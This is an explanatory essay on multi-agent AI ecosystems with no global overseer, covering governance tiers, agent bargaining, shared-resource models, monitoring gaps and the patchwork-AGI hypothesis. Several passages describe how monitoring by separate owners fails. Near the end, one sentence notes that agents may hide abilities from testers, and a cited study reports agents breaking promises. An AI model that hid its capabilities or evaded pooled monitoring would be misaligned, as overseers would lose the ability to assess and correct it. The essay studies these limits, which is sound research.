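# AI ecosystems without a global overseer

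## What does it mean that nobody oversees the whole?

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts in several steps towards a goal, with some independence from the people it works for. Most agents in use in 2026 combine a large language model with software that lets the model use tools. The agent makes a plan, acts on it (for example, by sending a message or placing an order), checks the result and repeats these steps until it finishes the task. Companies and individuals run large numbers of these agents, which have started to interact with one another. Each owner can watch and correct its own agents, but no person or organisation can watch all of them together.

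*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent that share an order record with three entries: coffee, 03-07-2026, 18. This means 18 bags on 7 March to the buyer's side and 18 crates on 3 July to the supplier's. If the record also passed through an ordering tool run by a third company, the buyer's staff could check their agent's log and find a correct order, the supplier's staff could check theirs and find a correct sale, and the third company could confirm that a well-formed message went through. Someone would have to compare the two logs to find the mistake, and nobody has both.

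The buyer and the supplier are each a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Local supervision* means that people watch, correct and stop only the agents they own or operate, and both firms in the example do this properly. The *ecosystem* consists of all the interacting agents and the people, firms, markets and infrastructure they work through, so it includes the ordering tool as well as the two agents. *Global oversight* would mean that one party could see the whole ecosystem, judge it and intervene anywhere in it.

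The lack of a global overseer is easy to confuse with a multipolar scenario. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short AI Alignment Forum glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara, defines this as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and notes that the idea features in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The definition concerns how power is spread among AIs, not whether anyone oversees them. A human organization could still inspect every agent in a world of many evenly matched ones, and a single dominant AI might have nobody overseeing it.

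### Seeing, judging, stopping, repairing

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviewed how management scholars and AI rules use the word "oversight" and found it mixed up with "control". The paper defines control as operational work, done before or while a system runs, to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid future ones. The paper calls the two together "supervision". In the wide sense that covers both, overseeing a system involves four tasks: seeing what is going on, judging whether it is acceptable, stopping it if it isn't, and repairing the damage.

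Each owner can see its own agents' messages and actions, but not the wider pattern those actions form with everyone else's. Online shops already face a mild version of this problem. *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports that retailers notice AI agents visiting their sites but cannot tie those visits to purchases. The shops have records of only part of the customer's path, even though nobody is hiding the rest from them.

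It is harder to judge what agents do than to see it. *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, could see everything. For a week, agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees over the office messaging system. They closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human approval. Anthropic also ran three extra copies of the market for research. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The weaker model cost people money. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the fair middle. Twenty-eight people had Haiku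 in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. When Anthropic showed them their results from every version without saying which model had acted for them, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

This was a pilot with volunteers from a single company and small sums at stake, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real markets. How Anthropic found the gap matters more than its size. It knew which model was acting under each name, and it had run the same market several times. An ordinary market runs only once, so someone who read every message in it would still not learn that the bike might have sold for $65. A complete log would therefore not by itself let anyone judge the whole. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that overseers must understand a system's parts, how they interact and how the system responds to change. An owner may know this about its own agent, but nobody has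 even a list of the ecosystem's parts.

Local supervision looks strongest when an agent has to be stopped. An owner can switch its agent off, cap its spending or take away its tools. It can refuse to deal with someone else's agent, but it can't switch that agent off. This limit becomes serious when a failure spreads through *shared infrastructure*, meaning the models, tools, registries, networks and payment systems that many agents depend on. Reid and colleagues conclude that no operator could halt such a spread alone, and add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everybody's business to try.

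After something goes wrong, an owner can rewrite its agent's instructions and restore its own files, but it cannot take back data the agent has sent to another firm. Undoing a deal that the agent has closed with another firm requires that firm's consent, a contractual dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed.

Whether a system has an overseer depends largely on where one draws its boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe it as two systems, one checking the other, or as one system with a person inside it, and the choice affects how people run the line. Similarly, in the coffee example, each firm's system has a competent supervisor, but if we treat the whole deal as one system, it has none.

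### Three tiers of governance

How much of this work anyone can do depends on what the owners of two interacting agents have in common. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs | Source of trust | Reach of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation runs every agent, as in an insurer's internal claims pipeline | Provenance: the organisation knows where each agent comes from | The organisation's control covers the whole system |
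| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or a mediator sets, as in an online marketplace | Mediation: the shared framework vouches for the participants | Each organisation controls its own agents; the framework controls what passes between them |
| Open environments | No common governing body | Verification where the means exist; otherwise there is none | Each organisation controls its own agents; anything further takes collective effort |

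In the first tier there is a global overseer, at least on paper, though an organisation that owns every agent can still fail to follow what they do. In the second tier a marketplace operator comes close to being a global overseer of its own marketplace, because it can watch the traffic, set the terms and expel participants. But it can't see beyond its own platform, and sellers, prices and agents constantly move between platforms. A large enough collection of marketplaces therefore belongs to the third tier when taken as a whole, even if each one is well run.

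Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment, whatever its agents are technically capable of. That is true of the agents it deploys, but less so of agents that other people send to it. A firm may build a customer-service agent for human customers, test it on human customers and classify it under singular governance. If a customer then sends a personal agent to argue about a refund, the system contains an agent that the firm neither built nor controls. Reid and colleagues warn about this case, which is slightly at odds with the idea that firms choose their tier.

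### How far agents had got by late 2026

Personal agents account for much of the visible activity in the open tier. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, came out in January 2026 and, as Reid and colleagues report, quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its users had it check in to flights, work through customer-service systems and manage their accounts on the open web, with no register of which parties were safe to deal with. A second open-source agent, Hermes, followed in March. By September OpenClaw had reached its second major version, which changed its installation, memory, security and collaboration features, among other things, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Private users need nobody's permission to run these agents, whereas a bank employee who wanted to run one at work would first need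 approval from a risk department.

Agents can also make payments. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. Holders of certain cards from two large banks can authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made it. Visa and Stripe launched equivalent systems over the same period. It is less certain how people will use them. Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, reports European research in which people were comfortable taking advice from an AI, but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money.

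Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew enormous attention in early 2026, claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found a misconfigured database that let them read all the platform's records, and they traced those agents to only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and that the platform couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The registration count is therefore poor evidence that 1.5 million agents were socialising there, but the case does show how hard the first of the four tasks is. Even though Moltbook was built for agents and had one operator and one database, outsiders learned roughly how many people were behind the accounts only because of a security lapse, and they still couldn't tell how many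 of the agents were real.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 "multi-agent coordination by design is rare" inside companies. Organisations had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose, even across their own departments, let alone with another company's. The main exception was coding, where one agent hands parts of a job to several others. Agents that dealt with outsiders usually dealt with people. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with human suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with hauliers who are mostly human too. The consultations covered a selection of firms in a market that changes by the month, so the finding may soon be out of date, but the economy of 2026 was not yet run by agents bargaining with agents.

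Agents also come into contact without anyone planning it. They edit the same documents, send requests to service desks meant for humans, and use the same public tools. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that agents can call through MCP, a widely used connection standard. The share of these tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent that picks a tool from a public directory may well be relying on another agent's work, even though nobody decided to connect the two.

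### Rules without an overseer

Contract and consumer law apply to a purchase whether or not an agent made it, and private rules are multiplying. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers set different limits on agents and that Amazon blocks outside agents altogether. An agent can now fill a basket with groceries and pay for them, but the retailer decides whether to allow it, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), which covers the autumn's policies. Card networks decide how an agent identifies itself at checkout.

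Political scientists use the term *polycentric governance* for arrangements like this, in which several independent authorities, each with limited powers, govern one domain. Their rules can be strict. On Amazon's site, Amazon's ban is as firm as any rule a world regulator could write. But nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents, or to order a shutdown that every platform must obey. The rules apply only to those who adopt them or who need something from the rule-maker, so an agent that one shop turns away can try the next. It is still unclear whether several limited authorities could together do an overseer's work, and whether a single world authority would be any safer.

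### What would count as success

People who disagree about whether such an ecosystem can "work" often have different tests in mind. The least demanding is *no catastrophe*, which an ecosystem passes if its agents together cause no harm from which humanity could not recover, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. A world full of fraud and bad bargains would pass. The test is hard to apply because a year without a disaster is little evidence about the chance of one in the next.

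A second test is *principals served*: the people and organisations that use agents get what they would want if they understood what had happened. The last clause matters. Project Deal's participants were broadly satisfied, including those whose agents had done measurably worse, so satisfaction alone is a weak measure of service. (One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which shows a fine grasp of his taste and perhaps not of his needs.)

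The most demanding test is *everyone affected served*, which includes people who have no agent in the deal and no say in it. Suppose the coffee buyer and the supplier sort out their misunderstanding, and their agents settle on delivery at four in the morning because the rate is lowest then. Both principals do well, but the delivery wakes the family living above the shop. Economists call this an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Reid and colleagues write mainly for organisations that deploy agents and leave the broad social effects to others, noting that losses such as dignity at work barely show up when a company adds up its risks.

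An ecosystem can pass one of these tests and fail another. Agents could serve their principals faithfully in every deal until the deals together caused a disaster. They could also never cause a disaster and still keep the family upstairs awake every night. The tests also require different amounts of oversight. Averting a catastrophe requires someone who can notice it coming and stop it. Serving everyone affected also requires someone to weigh the family's sleep against the price of coffee, and even a party that could see every log would need a justification for making that decision.

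## If every agent serves its own principal well, does the whole serve people?

Suppose every agent does exactly what its principal would want on reflection, so that none deceives its principal, misreads an instruction or pursues a goal of its own. If these agents together also served everyone they affected, including the family above the coffee shop, the world could do without a global overseer, because the principals would collectively be doing the overseer's job.

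### General capability without one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI could be a collection of services rather than the single powerful agent, directing everything toward one goal, that writers on AI risk had long pictured. By services he meant the tasks that developers build AI systems to perform, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Services can call on other services, and building new services can itself be a service. A wide enough collection could therefore do whatever a general agent could do, without any one system having all the abilities or rewriting itself to gain more.

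Drexler argues that AI systems can be safe because each has a limited task. A translation system may need deep knowledge of physics and psychology to translate well, but its task ends once it produces the text, so it gains nothing by planning beyond that. He also denies that many capable systems must amount to one agent. A client can take a design from one service and ask a competitor to find its faults, which would be pointless if both were the same agent with a single aim.

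This is a good reason to doubt that an ecosystem must turn into a single ruler. It doesn't show that the results would be good for people, and Drexler didn't claim that they would be. He pointed out that interacting rational agents need not reach even Pareto optimality, a state in which no change could help one party without hurting another. He also warned that a service to one person may threaten another, and that AI services could please people while harming them.

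### Bargaining in place of an overseer

The economist Ronald Coase observed in 1960 that a factory and the neighbours who breathe its smoke can make a deal. If it is clear who has which rights and bargaining costs nothing, they will keep trading until no remaining deal would help them both, and no regulator has to work out the right amount of smoke. In practice, though, someone has to find everybody affected, agree terms with them and check that they comply, and these *transaction costs* usually exceed what the deal is worth.

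Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, expect AI agents to cut such costs dramatically in digital markets. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, hopes for agents that act as people's "faithful representatives" and negotiate cheaply for them. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest version of the idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a price for diesel fumes on that street, and the truck's agent pays or chooses another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a joint price for a factory's extra emissions. Similarly, the agent of the family above the coffee shop could quote a price for deliveries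 at four in the morning, and the supplier would pay or come at eight.

Anthropic's Project Deal offers a little support for this vision, since 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like the one that had traded for them. But the conditions were about as favorable to Coasean bargaining as they could be. It was clear who owned goods such as snowboards, buyers and sellers met at the office to hand them over, and hardly anyone else had a stake in who got them.

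### How faithful agents can ruin a shared resource

A small model shows what can happen without a bargain. Suppose *n* firms each own one agent, and all the agents query the same public database. The database slows as traffic grows, which makes each query worth less. If the agents make X queries in total, each query is worth 100 − X pence to the firm whose agent makes it. An agent that makes x queries therefore earns its firm x(100 − X) pence.

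Together, the firms earn X(100 − X) pence. This is zero when X is 0 or 100 and highest halfway between, at X = 50, where they earn 50 × 50 = 2,500 pence.

For a single agent, let Y be the number of queries that all the others make. The agent earns x(100 − Y − x), which is zero when x is 0 or 100 − Y, so its best choice also lies halfway between them, at x = (100 − Y)/2. The firms are alike, so consider a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing its number of queries alone, in which every agent makes the same number. The others then make Y = (n − 1)x queries. Substituting this gives 2x = 100 − (n − 1)x, hence (n + 1)x = 100, and so x = 100/(n + 1).

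The agents make 100n/(n + 1) queries in total, which leaves each query worth 100/(n + 1) pence. Together they earn the product of the two, 10,000n/(n + 1)² pence.

| Agents | Queries by each | Total queries | Each firm earns | All firms earn | Each firm's share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 400 | 1,600 | 625 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 900 | 278 |
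| 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 25 |

With 99 agents, 96% of the possible benefit is lost, and every firm is worse off than if all of them had held back. Yet no agent is misaligned with its principal. Suppose one of the four owners in the second row decides that its agent's 20 queries are greedy and cuts them to 12.5, a quarter of the ideal total. Its own earnings fall from 400 to about 344, while each of the other three firms gains 150. Given what the owner wants, the correction was a mistake. A cleverer agent wouldn't help either, since 20 queries already earns its owner as much as possible given what the other three do.

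The problem is that an agent serving its own firm quite properly ignores the losses its queries cause other firms. When four agents share the ideal 50 queries equally, one more query gains the agent's own firm about 37.5 pence and costs the other three firms 37.5 pence between them.

The model is often too bleak because its agents choose once and never meet again. Agents that deal with one another repeatedly can reward restraint and punish greed. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fishing and forest communities that limited their own use through local rules. But those communities had to see who took what, which is harder when the users are software and new ones can appear every minute.

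### What experiments add

In several experiments, groups of agents also behaved worse than their members' individual behaviour would suggest, for reasons that have little to do with rival owners. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks set in either a consultancy or a software company. The teams met business goals better but followed the ethical standards their developer had trained them on less closely. Agents given a narrow part of a job overlooked the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones. A position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), reports that changing only the order in which agents speak can greatly alter a group's decisions, even when every agent has the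 same instructions about fairness.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews work of this kind and concludes that "alignment does not compose", but it cautions that the studies define alignment in different ways and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. Better training might therefore fix the problem in the teams, but not in the database model, where the agents are perfectly loyal by assumption. That model shows that such a situation is possible, but not how often real agents meet it. Shen's teams also worked for one organisation, which could in principle have read every message and reorganised the teams.

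### People outside the deal

The database model counts only the firms that own agents, but the same formula can describe a good outcome once other people are counted. If the firms are sellers, x is the quantity each sells, and 100 − X is the price buyers will pay, it becomes a model of competition that Augustin Cournot published in 1838. The sellers' earnings collapse as before, but buyers gain. A single seller offers 50 units at a price of 50, whereas 99 sellers offer 99 units in total at a price of 1. The benefit to buyers beyond what they pay rises from 1,250 to about 4,900. If the sellers' agents learned to hold the total at 50, they would serve their principals very well, but they would be acting as a cartel and buyers would lose that gain.

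In other cases outsiders lose. Suppose that each database query also costs the people who live beside the data centre 20 pence in noise. With four agents, the firms earn 1,600 pence and the neighbours lose 1,600, so the net gain is zero. With nine, the firms earn 900 and the neighbours lose 1,800. Even a perfect agreement among the firms would only reduce the total to 50 queries, because the firms have no reason to count the noise, while the best total for the firms and neighbours combined is 40.

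Unlike the neighbours, future people can't get an agent of their own. Nobody can ask them what they want, and they can neither pay for restraint nor accept compensation for harm. People alive today could appoint an agent to speak for them, but it would hardly make sense to say that this agent served its supposed principals faithfully, because people alive today would also have to write its instructions and set its budget, and future people could never dismiss it.

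Employment may be a case where harm to outsiders also hurts the firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all the wages it saves, but the workers it lays off spend less, and the lost sales are spread across all N firms in the market, so the firm that caused the loss bears only 1/N of it. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best even for the owners as a group, whatever its rivals do. In an illustrative example with seven firms, they replace 65% of their workers, although replacing 35% would maximise their joint profit. Workers lose as well, so this isn't a transfer from labour to capital. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs and spent more, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that unlikely, given the record of past layoffs, but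 their model is theoretical and doesn't measure how AI has affected demand so far.

### What a bargain needs

Coase's answer to all this is that the parties should negotiate, which requires, among other things, that they know who holds which right. Suppose the firms in the data centre example already act together. If they have the right to make noise, they will choose 50 queries, and the neighbours can pay them to stop at 40. Stopping there costs the firms 100 pence and spares the neighbours 200, so any payment between those amounts benefits both. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the firms must buy permission for their 40 queries, for between 800 and 2,400 pence. Both bargains end at 40 queries, as Coase predicted, but compared with having no noise, the neighbours end up at least 900 pence worse off if the firms hold the right and up to 1,600 pence better off if they hold it themselves.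 Krier accepts this and calls the starting allocation of rights a constitutional choice, which democratic politics must make. He adds that a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs cash, so the price needn't reflect how much the harm matters to him.

When rights are in dispute, the parties may never negotiate a price. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that agents negotiate licences between individual creators and AI companies. It counts about 280 licensing deals as of April 2026, with large publishers prominent among them, so there is room for cheaper bargaining. But courts were still deciding whether a company needs a licence to train a model on published work, and a company that expects to win has little reason to pay. Jurcys and Fenwick also want such markets supervised, because they expect agents to miscoordinate, fight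 and collude.

Deals also have to hold. If the four firms with the database agree on 12.5 queries each, each firm's earnings rise from 400 to 625. But one firm can break the agreement, raise its queries to about 31 and earn 977, while the other three drop to 391, slightly less than they earned before the agreement.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested how enforcement affects cooperation between two agents. The agents cross a board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. Each agent starts with chips the other may need and can promise to cover some of the other's steps. Without enforcement, the agents broke 32% of these promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model. Contracts that the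 game's software carried out automatically raised the agents' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where both agents needed help, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with an automatic contract, and only 46% with a contract in ordinary language. In the ordinary-language games, the agents seem to have relied on a vague agreement and stopped making the further trades they needed.

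The games were short, had only two players and used six models that others have since surpassed, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The set-up is more instructive. The promises held because the game's software could monitor both players, move their chips and cut a defaulter's score to zero. Krier likewise relies on a state that enforces contracts. He also relies on it to forbid harms that no one could price, since a person who intends to release a pathogen isn't trying to make a deal.

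For the whole to serve people, everyone affected must also take part, on terms that aren't hopelessly unequal. In Project Deal, sellers with the stronger model got $24.18 on average from buyers with the weaker one, but $18.63 from buyers who also had the stronger one. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites experiments by Laurito and colleagues in which language models tended to prefer products and papers whose descriptions were written by other language models. A person without an agent might therefore lose out before any negotiation begins.

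In a large group, any member may hold out for more. For a building project that needs every homeowner's consent, Krier proposes a club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer to the developer. He argues that inflating the figure would only risk the deal. But if the offer depends on the entries, inflating one also raises the offer, and on a street of 500 houses each owner can hope that their own inflated figure won't kill the project. Krier also proposes charging owners a percentage of whatever price they claim. That might well work, but somebody has to be able to impose the charge on owners who would rather not join.

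### Why honest agents can miss a good deal

Private information can stop a worthwhile trade even when both parties are willing, their rights are clear and a reliable court is available. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer who alone knows what a good is worth to them and a seller who alone knows what it costs. Each has only a rough idea of the other's figure, and the ranges of possible figures overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade makes sense. Under these conditions, no trading procedure can guarantee a deal whenever the good is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, unless it forces someone to take part or brings in money from outside.

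The reason is that the procedure must make honesty each side's best strategy. A buyer gains by understating what the item is worth to them, and a seller by overstating their cost. To remove both temptations and still complete every worthwhile trade, the procedure would have to charge the buyer only the seller's true cost and pay the seller the buyer's full value. Each side would then receive the entire gain from the trade, but the trade produces that gain only once, so a third party would have to make up the difference.

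*Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language-model agents, uses a setting in which each agent knows its own principal's value or cost and knows only that the other side's figure lies between 20 and 100, with every value equally likely. No voluntary procedure without a subsidy can do better here than to complete the trades in which the value exceeds the cost by at least 20. Sealed offers can achieve this if the two sides trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. An agent whose principal values the good at 70 should then offer 60, and one whose principal has a cost of 60 should ask for about 67. They fail to trade and lose a gain of 10, even though each agent has followed its principal's interests. The procedure misses about 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the possible gain, because the trades it misses are the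 small ones.

If agents could prove to each other what their instructions are, they could no longer bluff, but their principals would have good reason to give them a distorted figure. In ordinary markets, competition among many buyers and sellers makes bluffing pointless, and the loss shrinks quickly as their numbers grow. Larger numbers make the problem worse when many people share a harm or benefit. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone must consent to a shared project and can conceal what it is worth to them, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the project is clearly worth having. The truck and the child with asthma are therefore a promising case for Krier's bargaining agents, but the air over a city is a much harder one because so many people share it.

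### Restraint among less scrupulous rivals

The discussion so far has assumed that all agents are equally loyal to their owners and equally self-interested on their behalf. But some principals will want their agents to hold back for other people's sake, and some developers will build restraint in. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Bariach and Law (2026) describe a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten go on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. They fear that agents with good values will likewise lose ground to agents with worse values or none, because agents lack the norms, reputations and laws that give people a reason for restraint.

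The story is only a parable, but the formula from the database gives an idea of the pressure to abandon restraint. If a hundred boats share a fishing ground and all hold back, taking half a unit each, each earns 25. If ninety hold back while ten take whatever earns them the most, those ten take 5 units each and still earn 25, but the ninety earn only 2.5. A restrained captain who joins the ten goes from 2.5 to about 21, and leaves the remaining 89 slightly worse off. Restraint still helps, since every boat would earn about 1 if none held back, but it is very hard to defend to an owner who can see what the other boats brought home.

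Krier expects competition to push agents "to become powerful and loyal advocates for their users", and sees this as a benefit. Bariach and Law worry about much the same pressure. If customers switch to whichever agent gets them the most, agents that cheat their users will disappear, and so may agents that get less for their users to avoid harming third parties. Krier answers that agents should be loyal within the law, which no customer can override. If Bariach and Law mean that agents face no such constraint, they go too far, because contract law and some retailers' bans already apply to agents. But those rules deter breaches only to the extent that someone can detect them and trace them to an owner.

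### When good parts do make a good whole

Aligned agents most easily form an aligned whole when each agent's actions affect only its own principal. Drexler's translation system comes close to this, as do many of the errands people give their agents.

When agents' actions affect people other than their principals, faithful agents can still produce a good result if each principal is charged for the full harm its agent does to others. With four firms using the database, a fee of 50 pence per query would cover both the slowdown for the other firms and the noise for the neighbours. Each agent, still serving only its own firm, would then make 10 queries, giving the ideal total of 40. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a similar conclusion about layoffs. In their model, only a tax on automation, set equal to the harm that firms would otherwise ignore, fully corrects the problem. A bargain can replace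 a fee if rights are clear, promises are kept, everyone affected takes part and private information doesn't prevent a deal.

The principals might also care about one another and about the neighbours. An agent that served such a principal faithfully would take the noise into account even without a fee. But a loyal agent can't make up for a principal's lack of concern, and if just ten boats out of a hundred have indifferent owners, the rest lose out by caring. The law or the developer would have to set limits that also bind indifferent principals.

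Each of these remedies requires knowledge that no single owner has. The right fee is 50 pence with four firms and nearly 56 with nine, so whoever sets it must know how many agents use the database, how heavily they use it and what the neighbours can hear.

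## What can local supervisors neither see nor stop?

Owners who see only their own agents can miss a danger, just as they can miss the right fee for a shared database. Reid and colleagues call this the population-scale monitoring gap.

### A rise in price that no owner can detect

Suppose 1,000 cafés each own an agent that buys one sack of coffee a week. The price normally averages £200, with a standard deviation of £10, so a café pays between £190 and £210 in about two weeks out of three. Each café's price varies independently. Then something, perhaps a fault in a widely used pricing tool, raises the average by £1, a tenth of a standard deviation.

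No owner can notice this from one price. Suppose every owner investigates any price above £220. Normally 2.3% of prices are that high, and after the change 2.9% are. An owner who sees one has learnt almost nothing, because most of these prices would have been above £220 anyway.

The average of all 1,000 prices is much steadier than any single price, because high and low prices largely cancel out. Its typical error, called the standard error, is the standard deviation of one price divided by the square root of the number of prices, which here is £10/√1,000, or about 32p. A rise of £1 is about 3.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce an average that high in only about one normal week in 1,300. Someone with all the prices would have good reason to investigate after a single week. A café with only its own prices would need 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, to collect equally strong evidence.

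### What it takes to pool the readings

Rivals that exchange current prices may break competition law, but the cafés could get much of the benefit without doing so. Suppose each owner reports only whether this week's price was above or below its usual average. About 540 owners would then report "above" instead of the normal 500, which is still a difference of 2.5 standard errors. Sharing only the alarms would work much less well, because the cafés would report about 29 alarms instead of 23, well within ordinary weekly variation. Incident reports help when a failure is large in at least one place, but they can't reveal a shift that is small everywhere.

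| What the owners pool | Distance from normal, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 prices | 3.2 |
| "Above" or "below" from all 1,000 cafés | 2.5 |
| Prices from the 250 cafés that agree to take part | 1.6 |
| Only alarms for prices above £220 | 1.3 |
| All 1,000 prices, with a correlation of 0.01 between cafés | 0.95 |

The owners must also measure the same thing. If one café in ten starts including £10 of delivery in the price it records, the average rises by £1, just as it would if every café had raised its price by £1. Reid and colleagues therefore want organisations that trade through agents to agree on what terms such as "delivery" and "place order" mean.

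They also need to trust the reports. Fifty fake cafés that each reported a price of £180 would bring the average back to £200, and no single report would look strange. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues propose a shared system of identities, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and records that each participant signs with a cryptographic key. A signature shows who vouched for a record, but the record can still be false.

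The example's most fragile assumption, shown in the last row of the table, is that prices vary independently. A bad harvest or a change in the exchange rate moves every café's price at once, and an update to a model that many of the agents use might do the same. These shared movements don't cancel out in the average. A correlation of just 0.01 between any two cafés' prices, far too small for their owners to notice, cuts the signal from 3.2 standard errors to less than one. Even a million cafés would only bring it to 1.0.

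An investigator could get around this by comparing cafés that use the suspect tool with cafés that don't. Anything that moves all prices equally drops out of the comparison, and if half the cafés use the tool, the £1 gap reaches 3.2 standard errors after four weeks. But the investigator has to suspect the tool already and know which cafés use it. A monitor that instead checked 1,000 unrelated figures a week against the same threshold would raise nearly one false alarm a week.

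### Abilities that no single agent has

A pool of readings can only reveal changes in what somebody has thought to measure, and what agents can do as a group may be harder to measure than a price. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Krier co-wrote, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Under its *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, this level of ability may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent in the group is generally capable.

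They illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent searches for market news and company filings, a second extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and a third runs code to analyse the trends. A fourth agent, which hands out these jobs, combines the results into a summary. Together they can produce a financial analysis that no single agent can produce alone.

Tomašev and colleagues think such groups could form without anyone planning them. Businesses often prefer a cheap specialist model to an expensive general one, and common communication standards make it easier for specialists to find and hire one another. The network might change gradually, as it gains skills one at a time, or suddenly, if someone introduces better software for dividing tasks among existing agents.

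A developer who tests these four agents separately would correctly conclude that none of them can produce the report alone. Testing every possible group quickly becomes impossible as the number of agents grows. A thousand agents can form about 41 billion different teams of four, so a laboratory that tested one team every second would need some 1,300 years. Testers could start with the likeliest teams, but the agents belong to different owners, who may not lend them out. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation can build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, though the results are only as good as its guesses about how those agents were built. They also point out that one success proves an agent has an ability, but repeated failures don't prove it lacks one, particularly if the agent has a reason to hide it.

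It may also be unclear when a patchwork AGI has arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for "collective capability signatures", which are signs that a network routinely solves tasks in a wide enough range of subjects that none of its members can solve alone. A monitor could track the hardest tasks that teams of agents complete, or look for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Both methods require data on who works with whom across the whole network. Reid and colleagues report that the infrastructure for such measurements in open environments doesn't exist yet.

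Any company shows that groups can do things their members can't. The stronger hypothesis, that general ability will appear in groups of AI agents before it appears in a single model, is much less certain. Tomašev and colleagues based their view partly on how uneven single models were in 2025, when most could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. By late 2026, single agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so one model may become general before any group does. The paper doesn't measure how much a group adds to its best member, and its stated subject is a future large-scale network, not the present one. The testing problem would remain even if a single model became general first, because stronger agents can also form stronger groups.

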